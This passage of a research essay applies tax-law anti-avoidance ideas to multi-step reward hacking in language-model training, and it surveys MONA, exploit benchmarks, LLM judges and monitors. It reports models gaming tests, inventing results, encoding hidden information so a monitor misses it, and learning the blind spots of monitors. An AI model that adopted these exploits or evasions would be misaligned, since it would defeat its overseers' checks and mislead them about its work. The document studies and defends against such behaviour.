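A judge of the whole record could also try to identify the step at fault and penalize only that. This was very hard for models in 2025, when the best one tested on *TRAIL*, a set of agent records with errors marked by people, scored 11% at both naming and locating the errors. Newer models are probably better, but in the delivery task there may be no single step at fault.

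### Approving one step at a time

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method that deliberately keeps the steps separate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking even when nobody can detect it. *MONA* defines such hacking as an undesired strategy with a high return in which at least two steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient. This definition is close to the mutual interdependence test.

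Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that come later. It chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA removes the later rewards and substitutes an overseer's forecast. It maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

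In the delivery task, saving the worked examples is harmless but does little to fix the charges, so even an overseer who suspected nothing would approve of it less than correcting the formula. Loading the examples might still earn an immediate reward when the tests pass, but none of that reward would go to the earlier actions that prepared for it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, using the same rewards for both:

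- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held out. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better code.
- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, without triggering a monitor that penalized any mention of it. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without that information.
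- An agent in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. With MONA, it did the job as intended.

In the first setting, the researchers confirmed that the policies trained with MONA also tried multi-step exploits. The policies did not learn these exploits because the early steps earned no credit for the later reward.

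This protection depends on how the overseer forms its forecast. In a version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The model learned to hint at nationality in ways the frozen copy picked up, and the exploit returned. Approval has to rest on whether a step seems sensible beforehand, so MONA will also miss good strategies the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and experts at first took for a blunder.

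*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined how much an imperfect overseer might reduce performance. In the published results for a neural network in the grid world, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of runs. MONA with a perfect overseer led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. The best version still showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may mostly have been undertrained. Undertraining could also help explain the absence of hacking, since an agent that has learned very little has few chances to cheat.

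MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the programming setting, the model could still store the expected answers in a single turn of code-writing. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but shorter steps leave more of the planning to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues considered better monitoring sufficient for the systems of early 2025 and didn't recommend MONA for them.

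### Exploits in longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents cheat when honest solutions are available. The benchmark chains up to seven tasks, each needing the output of the one before. An agent might have to find an unusual period in a server's logs, extract the records from that period and match them to other data. The grader recalculates the intermediate results, so it can reject a forged file even if the format is right.

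Across 13 models, mostly from 2025, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model with much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The most common type of exploit, at 31%, was skipping required work, often by inventing an intermediate result. In one case, an agent made up accuracy figures for a model it had never trained.

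Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and increased sharply at five. Thaman attributes the jump to a change in grading, so chain length may not be the main reason. The fifth task in each chain is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, which means the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. Making the tasks harder had a similar effect. No model cheated less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, though that increase is too small to be reliable by itself.

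Models that exposed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits, usually presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. These rationales would help a reviewer apply the end result test. In the other 28% of exploits, the reviewer would have to infer the plan from the actions.

Checking individual steps can still prevent many exploits. Thaman reduced the overall exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by verifying steps explicitly, protecting the grader's files, randomising intermediate outputs and limiting what agents could read. Task success fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures worked on the exploits the models were already using, and Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler ones.

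*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in finished programs. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature alone, while hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together. All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. It reached 100 points on some of the largest tasks.

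Zhao and colleagues count this whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent can also fail the combined tests because it tried and failed to build a working system, and weaker models had larger gaps. In both cases, a reward based on the visible tests would reinforce the result. Tests of separate parts also become a poorer guide as the work gets larger.

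### How well models judge long records

A model usually has to give the verdict on a whole record. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk to test whether a judge needs the record at all. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs equally often. When told to check each step in the record, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. But each fault was confined to one step, so the judge didn't have to work out that several acceptable steps formed a scheme.

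Short tasks can be quite easy to judge. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of brief programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known exploits on problems with sound tests. Longer records cause more trouble:

- In *StepShield* (2026), a model judge's early-detection score for agents going off course fell from 0.71 on records of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on records of 15 to 20.
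- *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results gave no warning of this.
- Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had models choose the better of two agent records. The best averaged about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell sharply once the input passed 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and several judges did worse than guessing. Most of the benchmark's records are much shorter than that, so this part of the result rests on few cases.

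Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that judges often failed to penalize a violation at the end of a long, helpful session. This weakness is worrying in a judge that reviews whole records, because a multi-step exploit may produce its reward only in the last action.

More recent models still make many mistakes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) compared judges with expert labels on whether web agents had completed their tasks. The language models that wrote out their judgments were right 77% to 89% of the time when they called a run successful, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. They worked from shortened page text without screenshots, which may have made them less accurate. In training, a judge like this would reward some failures and leave a large share of successful runs unrewarded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on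 931 records of agents using phones and found that agents performed better when trained on the verdicts of better judges.

Comparing attempts may help a judge detect exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 synthetic programming records, about half of them containing exploits. GPT-5.2 scored 45% on a version of F1 when it judged records singly and 63% when it judged them in groups. GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, so a designer could group them without generating more. But the judge did better when more of the group was free of exploits, and it would have fewer such attempts for comparison once an exploit had spread.

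Long records also take a lot of processing. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a judge has to match hundreds of steps by a computer-using agent to dozens of subgoals. One request can contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes, and the researchers got this to work only with GPT-5.6 models. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a method that needs less processing, called SmartSnap, which trains agents to collect a few snapshots as evidence that they finished the task. The risk is that the agent chooses what the judge sees. In the delivery task, an accurate snapshot of 20 passing tests would leave out everything that mattered.

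### Where the transaction ends

To save money, a designer could show the judge only the last few actions. In the StepShield experiments, a judge that saw the five preceding steps even did slightly better at early detection than one that saw all of them, scoring 0.59 rather than 0.55. But if forty ordinary edits separate the file of worked examples from the command that loads it, a five-step window will miss the connection. Courts have a similar difficulty with time. Wood LLP lists the time between steps among the factors courts consider, and a taxpayer who can wait may be able to make connected steps look separate.

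Following dependencies is a better way to draw the boundary, at least for software. The designer can start from the output that earned the reward, find the files and values it relied on, and add the actions that created them, however early they came. This would connect the worked examples to the passing tests. It would also include many innocent actions. The method works only if the log records what each action read and wrote.

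A scheme can also span several attempts. If files remain in place between attempts, the policy might save the answers in one and load them in the next, and neither attempt's record would show the whole scheme. Training on each attempt separately gives the first no credit for the second's reward, much as MONA gives an early step no credit for a later step's reward. But the policy could still leave useful files behind by accident, and training would then reinforce any later attempt that exploited them. Restoring the environment before every attempt prevents this, but it doesn't suit tasks where the policy is supposed to build on its earlier work.

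With several agents, one might write the worked examples, another add the cache and a third connect them, each following a reasonable request. The reviewer would need all three logs and the messages between the agents. Those messages can matter a great deal. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents had discussed their tasks on an improvised channel before the Hugging Face break-in. Combining the logs makes the record longer, and judges are least reliable on long records. If all the agents share one verdict, a penalty also falls on the agent that added the cache only to make the program faster.

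## General anti-abuse clauses in rubrics and grader instructions

A judge that reads a whole record still needs grounds to reject a scheme that breaks no specific rule. Many tax systems provide such grounds through a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, which denies the tax benefit of abusive arrangements. New Zealand's, enacted in 1879, seems to have been the first. A designer can add a similar catch-all to a rubric, the written list of criteria that a model judge applies.

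### The parts of a GAAR

In a case the House of Lords decided in 1988, a British company called Bowater wanted to sell land for about £250,000. A tax on development gains applied to sales with a gain above £50,000. Bowater first sold a one-fifth share of the land to each of five sibling companies for £36,000, and each of them resold its share to the real buyer for £50,000. Each sibling company gained £14,000, so none owed the tax. Britain had no general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) at the time, and the Lords accepted the sales as genuine. In *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance* (2011), Prebble and Prebble think the scheme would probably have failed in New Zealand.

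Canada's GAAR is section 245 of its Income Tax Act. In *Canada Trustco* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada divided it into three questions:

1. Did the taxpayer receive a tax benefit?
2. Did the benefit come from an avoidance transaction, meaning one not arranged primarily for a genuine purpose other than the benefit?
3. Was the transaction abusive, meaning that it defeated the purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on?

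Bowater's scheme would probably meet all three conditions. It saved tax, the five sales had no obvious commercial purpose, and an exemption for small gains presumably wasn't meant for a £70,000 gain split into five parts. The abuse condition usually matters most, because many ordinary choices save tax and have no other motive. In Canada the government has to establish abuse, and the taxpayer wins if the abuse is unclear.

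A 2024 reform made the Canadian rule easier to apply. A transaction now counts as an avoidance transaction if getting a tax benefit was one of its main purposes, even if it wasn't the primary one. A significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse. The reform also added a penalty and a preamble confirming that the rule can apply whether or not Parliament foresaw the scheme.

The GAAR that Britain adopted in 2013 is harder to trigger. Under its "double reasonableness" test, an arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must also ask whether someone else could reasonably disagree. If someone could, the taxpayer keeps the benefit. Before using the rule, the tax authority must normally consult an independent advisory panel. Courts must consider the panel's opinion but don't have to follow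 it.

### How a vague clause keeps the rules simple

The tax scholar David Weisbach defended anti-abuse clauses in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). On Kaplow's reasoning, a lawmaker needn't write detailed rules for rare transactions. Weisbach argued that in tax, a rare transaction doesn't stay rare if the rules treat it too generously, because advisers find it and sell it. A lawmaker who relies on rules alone therefore has to cover every unusual transaction, and each new rule creates new boundaries to exploit. If an anti-abuse clause backs up the rules, they only have to give the right answer for ordinary transactions.

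Exploits spread in the same way during training. If the tests reward an exploit that appears in 10% of attempts, it can spread to most attempts in a run. A catch-all could let the designer leave the five sorting tests as they are. Without it, the designer has to keep adding tests, as the SocioHack researchers kept adding patches.

Only part of the effort that a general clause saves in law is also saved in grading. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) can take little work to run because it discourages people who never end up in court. A catch-all in a grader has no such deterrent effect, so a judge has to check a large share of attempts. One more rubric item adds little work if a model judge already applies the rubric to every attempt, but if the grader is a test suite, the designer has to add a judge.

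### Where to put the clause

A catch-all clause in the grader's instructions affects the policy through the reward, so the policy needs no information about the clause. Losing reward for one exploit may also train the policy to avoid related ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

The effect of a catch-all clause in the text the agent reads depends on how the model interprets it. The agents that Gomez tested, for example, received a written policy that banned altering tests whatever the outcome. A designer can use the same wording in the agent's text and the grader's instructions, so that the reward supports what the agent has read. However, a model that has read the grader's exact criteria may be able to evade them more easily.

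### Drafting a catch-all item

An item based on the Canadian questions might read:

> Give no credit if the answer to all three of these questions is yes. (1) Did a feature of the submission earn reward that the submission would not have earned without it? (2) Judging by the code and the log, was earning that reward one of the main reasons for the feature? (3) Does rewarding the feature defeat the purpose of the test it passed? For question 3, name that purpose and quote the lines you rely on, and answer no if a reasonable reviewer could accept the feature as a proper way to do the task.

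The final sentence is a version of the double reasonableness test. The requirement to quote resembles an instruction in *OPD Before RL* (2026) that required the judge to quote supporting text and forbade it from giving credit for a response's own claims of correctness.

The sorting function contains only the answers to the five visible lists. Without those answers it would pass no tests, and they have no other evident use. The tests were meant to check whether the function could sort any list, so rewarding it defeats their purpose, and no reasonable reviewer would accept the function.

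Suppose the function is a single line that calls the language's built-in sort. It would fail the tests without that line, so there is a benefit. Its purpose is harder to judge, because the built-in sort is both the quickest way to pass the tests and what most programmers would use. Under Canada's old standard, a judge might find that earning the reward wasn't the primary purpose, but under the new one, the judge would probably find that it was one of the main purposes. That is arguably true of almost anything a policy does after long training on test results, so the decision depends on abuse. The function sorts any list, as the tests required, but if the designer wanted to train the policy to write algorithms, rewarding it defeats that aim. The judge can't take that aim into account unless someone states it. Under the last sentence of the item, the submission keeps its credit. A designer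 who objects can ban built-in sorting in the task description, and a specific rule like this is better for such a common case.

Some researchers already use similar wording. A grading prompt in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists known exploits, adds "any other trick" that scores well but fails the evident intent of the request, and exempts answers that genuinely do the task, even mediocre ones. The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counted an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands showed its purpose, and left eleven borderline cases uncounted. This caution makes sense for published findings of cheating, but in training, leaving a high-scoring borderline case alone reinforces it.

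### Deducting points or voiding credit

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) takes away the whole benefit of an avoidance scheme. Rubrics usually add up points, so a catch-all clause that deducts only some of the points an exploit earns may be too weak. If an exploit earns five points and the clause deducts three, the exploit still gains two.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined this weakness in medical advice by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on doctors' criteria kept out of training. The model had learned to write very long answers that covered many easy points and sometimes buried the urgent one.

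The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger its failure clause, which names a fault such as delaying urgent care. Before training, the researchers added a needless high-risk medical test to sample answers, which raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8. After training with ProRubric, the model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, which is better than 26.0 but far below the untrained model. Grouping the original criteria without failure clauses recovered about a third of the loss, so the grouping may account for most of the improvement. The failure clauses were written for particular prompts, and a general clause might do worse.

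### What policies exploit in a rubric

A policy can exploit a judge that misapplies the rubric, or a rubric that leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures by having three frontier models regrade the answers. When a weak judge supplied the reward for medical answers, the share of newly earned credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

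The stronger judge didn't solve the other problem. The three models judged the trained model's answer better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but judged the untrained model's answer better on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. Listing what a good answer should contain is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way it might go wrong. Weisbach's argument for a catch-all is strongest in this situation. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for undesirable content but didn't test this.

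They also found that in 36% of the judges' errors, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. A judge that made this mistake with a three-part catch-all would reject honest work that met only one or two parts, so the item should have the judge answer a separate question for each part.

A catch-all can also be a convenient target because it appears in every rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that when a policy finds an easy way to satisfy a criterion shared by many prompts, training reinforces the trick on all of them. They removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, and a stronger judge's scores late in training were up to 7 points higher than without dropout. Random removal suits ordinary criteria better than a catch-all, because exploits earn their full reward in any step where the catch-all is missing.

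### Discovery and spread

Some flaws in a judge do damage much sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to study this. They gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus to its ordinary score:

biased score = ordinary score + α × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the favoured feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The features were certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the policy began getting the bonus by giving worse answers.

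They distinguish a bias's discoverability (how soon the policy starts to exploit it) from its exploitability (how fast the exploit then spreads). The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. On medical questions, exploitation began at step 68 for blessings, step 91 for favoured words and step 460 for self-praise. Within each of the two datasets, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training reinforced the feature along with the rest of the answer. These early exploits may also be the hardest for a catch-all clause to reject, since honest answers often share the feature.

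Exploitability depended more on how easily the model could produce the feature. When simply asked to, the model used the required format 66% of the time and produced each of the other features at least 95% of the time. The format exploit spread much more slowly than the others. Changing the bonus α between 0.3 and 1.0 affected when exploitation started but hardly changed how fast it spread. A catch-all that only reduces the reward for an exploit might therefore delay it without preventing it, though this comparison included no bonus smaller than 0.3.

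Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to estimate the delay. They multiplied how often a policy produced an exploit before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation took hold, the exploit with the highest product took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only six of those runs. The researchers had to plant the exploits by fine-tuning, because the original model almost never produced them.

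Suppose a policy uses an exploit in 2% of the 256 answers it writes at each step, and the judge accepts 60% of those, so about three exploits are rewarded per step. A catch-all clause that cuts acceptance to 20% reduces that to about one. In these experiments, the time before an exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to the number of rewarded exploits per step, so the clause would roughly triple that time.

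In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one exploit completely, and another exploit took hold every time. A specific ban can eliminate the exploit it names, but a general clause may reduce the acceptance of all exploits, including those nobody has listed.

### General and specific instructions

The closest 2026 comparison of general and specific instructions tested monitors, which flag suspected exploits separately from the grader. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming tasks where it could replace the function that ran the tests. A model judge received descriptions of the task and of reward hacking in general, but not of this loophole. Most runs ended in reward hacking even with a penalty for flagged attempts.

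They also tried probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained on general examples of deception failed in most runs too, while one trained on examples of the actual exploit largely suppressed it. This is decent evidence that specific knowledge helps, although it concerns training data for probes, not the wording of a judge's instructions. The specific probe also had to be trained on earlier runs in which the exploit had already spread.

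General instructions worked better with a better judge. In another task, the model learned to fill biographies with invented facts, and the original judge, again given a generic description, did nothing to prevent this. Wong and colleagues then switched to a more capable judge, flagged answers more readily and used easier tasks. With these changes, the rate of reward hacking was 86 percentage points lower than without a monitor. The first two changes mattered most. Flagging more readily is the opposite of double reasonableness, which gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. Designers who can tolerate more false alarms may therefore want to leave the double-reasonableness sentence out of the catch-all, though the effect of false alarms on legitimate new solutions is a separate problem.

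### The rule-of-law objection

The usual objection to a GAAR is that people can't tell in advance what it forbids. Every law has some unclear cases, but Prebble and Prebble suggest that all of a GAAR's cases may be unclear, since legislators enact it for schemes they can't foresee. They compare it with a 1935 Danzig decree that made it a crime to do whatever deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling". They conclude that GAARs breach the rule of law but are justified, because tax avoiders exploit the law's formality, usually know that they are doing so, and risk losing money rather than going to prison.

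Only some parts of the objection apply to a model in training. People need notice of what a rule forbids because they have to choose before a court rules. A model can learn from the reward without notice. Notice still matters when the clause is in text the model reads, because a model can't follow an instruction it doesn't understand.

The argument from liberty against general anti-abuse clauses is much weaker in AI training than in law. The argument is that people aren't free if they don't know the limits of their rights, or if the state subjects them to rules they couldn't have chosen to avoid. But a designer who withholds a reward from a policy in training takes away nothing the policy was entitled to.

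Equal treatment matters less for fairness here than it does in law, but inconsistent verdicts can still weaken the training signal. Suppose a judge applies the catch-all correctly with probability a, makes its errors at random, and voids the reward of any attempt it flags. An exploit that always passes the tests earns 1 − a on average, while honest work that passes 40% of the time earns 0.4a. At 90% accuracy, honest work earns 0.36 and the exploit 0.10, so training favours honest work. The two earn the same when the judge is about 71% accurate, or about 95% accurate if honest work passes only 5% of the time.

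A judge can be fairly erratic and still train a policy well, provided its errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time. These suppressed reward hacking as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. The real monitors' mistakes followed a pattern, which the policy learned. Lawyers value certainty partly because people can plan around a court that is predictably wrong, but a policy trained against a predictably wrong judge will tend to learn whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

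## Language models as judges of purpose

The last question in the catch-all item is whether a reward would defeat the purpose of a test. Lawyers call reading a rule in light of its purpose purposive interpretation, or purposivism. The judge works out what problem the lawmaker wanted the rule to solve, and prefers a reading of the words that solves it. Evidence of the purpose can include a statement in the statute, the circumstances in which the legislature passed it, and committee reports. A language model acting as judge has similar material in the task description, the tests and any notes the designer left.

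Tax lawyers have long tried to use purposivism against avoidance, and it is less decisive than it sounds. Its appeal for reward hacking is that an exploit is by definition something the designer didn't intend.

### Why purpose is not enough

Many tax scholars define a tax shelter as a deal that complies with a statute's text but not its purpose. Choi (2022), in *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, argues that this definition also covers a lot of tax planning that everyone accepts.

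Black & Decker, the toolmaker, put $561 million in cash into a new company, which also took on about $560 million of liabilities that might fall due later. The new company was therefore worth about $1 million. Black & Decker sold it for that amount, then claimed a tax loss of around $560 million using two sections of the tax code that left the liabilities out of the calculation. The government argued that Congress had written this exception for companies that transfer assets together with the liabilities attached to them, and had never considered a transfer of only cash and liabilities. Congress later amended the statute to block such deals.

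Choi's objection is that Congress never contemplated many legitimate arrangements either:

- In a "double-dummy" merger, the shareholders of two companies swap their shares for shares in a new holding company. They pay no tax, under a section written mainly for people setting up a single business, even though the code has a separate section for mergers.
- A business that deducts expenses when it pays them can pay January's rent in December and take the deduction a year early. The historical record has almost nothing on whether Congress wanted this, but courts have allowed it for decades.
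- Since 1996, many businesses have been able to choose between corporate and partnership taxation by ticking a box. None of the usual accounts of why the corporate tax exists supports giving them the choice.

Some scholars fill such gaps with general principles they find in the structure of the tax code, for example that nobody should deduct the same dollar twice. Choi replies that these principles are subjective and often contested, and that it would be odd to find a coherent set of them in a code assembled from separate political compromises. Choi argues that people who call a transaction a tax shelter really mean that it violates the policy preferences of tax experts.

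Choi therefore proposes supplementing purpose with pragmatism and doctrinalism. When the statute's purpose gives no answer, a pragmatist asks which result would be better policy. A doctrinalist applies established doctrines, such as economic substance, which adapt more slowly but let taxpayers predict the result. Choi wants agencies to be pragmatic when they issue guidance in advance, and courts to rely mainly on doctrine when they judge completed transactions. He based this split partly on courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

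The same problem arises in training. The designer foresaw neither stored answers nor a brilliant new sorting algorithm. A model judge given only the purpose must settle unclear cases by its own preferences. Choi's split suggests a better arrangement. Before training, the designer makes the policy choices, such as whether a function may call the built-in sort, and writes them into the judge's instructions. During training, the judge answers fixed questions, such as whether the function works on lists it hasn't seen. The change in American law on deference doesn't matter here, because the designer controls both the guidance and the judge.

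### A hierarchy of judges

A speculative proposal from August 2026 arranges graders like a system of courts. An attempt passes through it in this order:

1. A first verifier reads the trajectory and checks both the result and how the policy reached it. It can write new tests aimed at weaknesses it suspects, and it has an archive of exploits that earlier versions of the policy tried. Its report contains a verdict, evidence that others can check, and the probability that a higher verifier will agree.
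2. A second-order verifier, trained separately and given more computing power, reviews disputed cases. It reads the first verifier's report and the policy's own account of what it did. It can also rewind the attempt, change something and run it again, as in a counterfactual check.
3. A person decides the cases that remain uncertain.

An attempt that is found to be clean receives its normal reward. If the second-order verifier confirms an exploit, the attempt receives a penalty and the exploit goes into the archive. If the task turns out to be ambiguous, the designer can mark the attempt as unresolved and leave it out of training. The policy may also appeal against a broken task or a faulty verifier.

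The first verifier has its own reward, based on the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. If it gives a 90% chance that its finding will stand, it loses 0.01 when the finding stands and 0.81 when the higher verifier overturns it. This discourages the first verifier from overstating or understating its confidence.

The archive gives the verifier an advantage that grows during training, because the verifier can look up past exploits while the policy retains them only through changes to its weights. But a verifier rewarded for finding faults may start reporting them where there are none, and the policy would then learn to write excessively defensive code. Requiring the verifier to explain why each new test follows from the task would help. The policy and the verifier could also settle on the same misreading of the task, with the verifier writing plausible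 tests and the policy passing them. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unknown how often either problem would occur.

### Methods from legal theory

The proposal contains little about how a judge should interpret a task. That question belongs to legal alignment, a field that studies how law can guide the design of AI systems. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) divide the field into work on making AI systems comply with the content of laws, work that borrows methods of legal interpretation, and work that copies legal institutions. They list purposivism and textualism among the available methods but don't choose between them.

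In the training methods that Kolt and colleagues describe, a model judges outputs against a written rule, such as the document a developer calls its model's constitution, and training makes outputs that fit the rule more probable. Legal methods could help when the rule is vague or two of its principles conflict. Kolt and colleagues also point to the legal practice of making officials give reasons, which lets others review a decision they couldn't supervise as it happened. But they warn that a model's stated reasons often fail to explain its output. They also thought that models could not yet reason well enough to apply broad principles such as justice and fairness, though they expected this to change. Working out what five sorting tests were for is a much narrower problem than applying such principles.

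*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models directly to judges. The prompt is a new case, the training data serve as precedent, and the output is a kind of ruling. When precedent supports several answers, a judge needs a further standard to choose among them, and alignment is the attempt to give a model that standard. Caputo pairs two theories of how judges choose with two alignment methods. Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should decide by the principles that make best sense of the law as a whole corresponds to Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning as analogy between cases corresponds to case-based methods, which give the model a collection of past decisions.

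Caputo's judge is mostly the model that acts, but the pairing of principles and cases also applies to graders. Suppose a policy submits a function that calls the built-in sort. A judge with principles might have to decide whether "solve the user's problem" matters more than "show the skill the task is testing". A judge with cases might compare the new task with one case in which the designer accepted the built-in sort for cleaning up a spreadsheet and another in which the designer rejected it in an algorithms exercise. Cases like these can convey a designer's preferences that nobody has managed to put into words, and Choi thinks the definition of a tax shelter depends on roughly this kind of preference.

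In Constitutional AI, the judge picks the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions become the reward used to train the policy. An exception the judge makes for good reasons therefore affects the policy only if the second model learns to predict it.

### An auditor that reads activations

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, to score new answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a small classifier, the Auditor, which estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. Its only input is the reward model's internal activations just before the score, so it never reads the answer itself.

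They trained it against a language model called the Hacker, which learned to earn high scores from the reward model while avoiding detection. The researchers kept a store of exploits that the Auditor had missed and trained it on them again, so it wouldn't forget old exploits while learning new ones. They then froze the Auditor and used it to train a separate policy, with the reward

R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. On a test set of high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%.

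On programming tasks, the open model Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 56.9% of cases after ordinary training and in 18.4% with the Auditor. With the Auditor, it also solved slightly more problems on held-out tests, 38.4% compared with 37.1%. The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of genuine answers and exploits, depending on the task. The reward model's own scores hardly separated genuine answers from exploits, averaging 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading the text, did better than the reward model but worse than the Auditor. A current model might narrow that gap, since GPT-4 is now old.

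The Auditor can't identify which purpose an answer defeated. Any information it has about purpose comes from the preferred answers it was trained on, so if those reflect a bad preference, it will fail to flag exploits that share it. It also worked poorly on some kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on flattery could detect padding, and one trained on padding could detect flattery, but neither did much better than chance at detecting gamed code. The method requires access to the reward model's activations, which an outside reviewer may not have.

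### Predicting which flaw gets exploited first

All these judges will have flaws. The November 2026 study by Lyu and colleagues, whose method of predicting the first exploit came up earlier, offers a way to find the most urgent one before training starts. They call the quantity behind the prediction a flaw's exposure:

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is how often the policy produces the pattern before training, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it, meaning the share of such wrong answers that it accepts. Exposure is thus the number of times per step that the exploit earns a reward at the start.

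The policy was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answering mathematics problems. Seven different judges compared its answers with the correct ones and supplied the only reward. The researchers planted 14 kinds of worthless answer in the policy at different rates, then ran GRPO 36 times:

- 24 runs combined four judges, hard or easy problems, and three starting policies.
- Nine runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
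- Three runs used a policy with nothing planted in it.

Exposure identified the first exploit in all 12 runs where one took hold, and in each of six later runs with only two planted patterns. In four of those six, the judge accepted the losing pattern more often, but the policy produced the winning pattern at least 3.6 times as often as the losing one.

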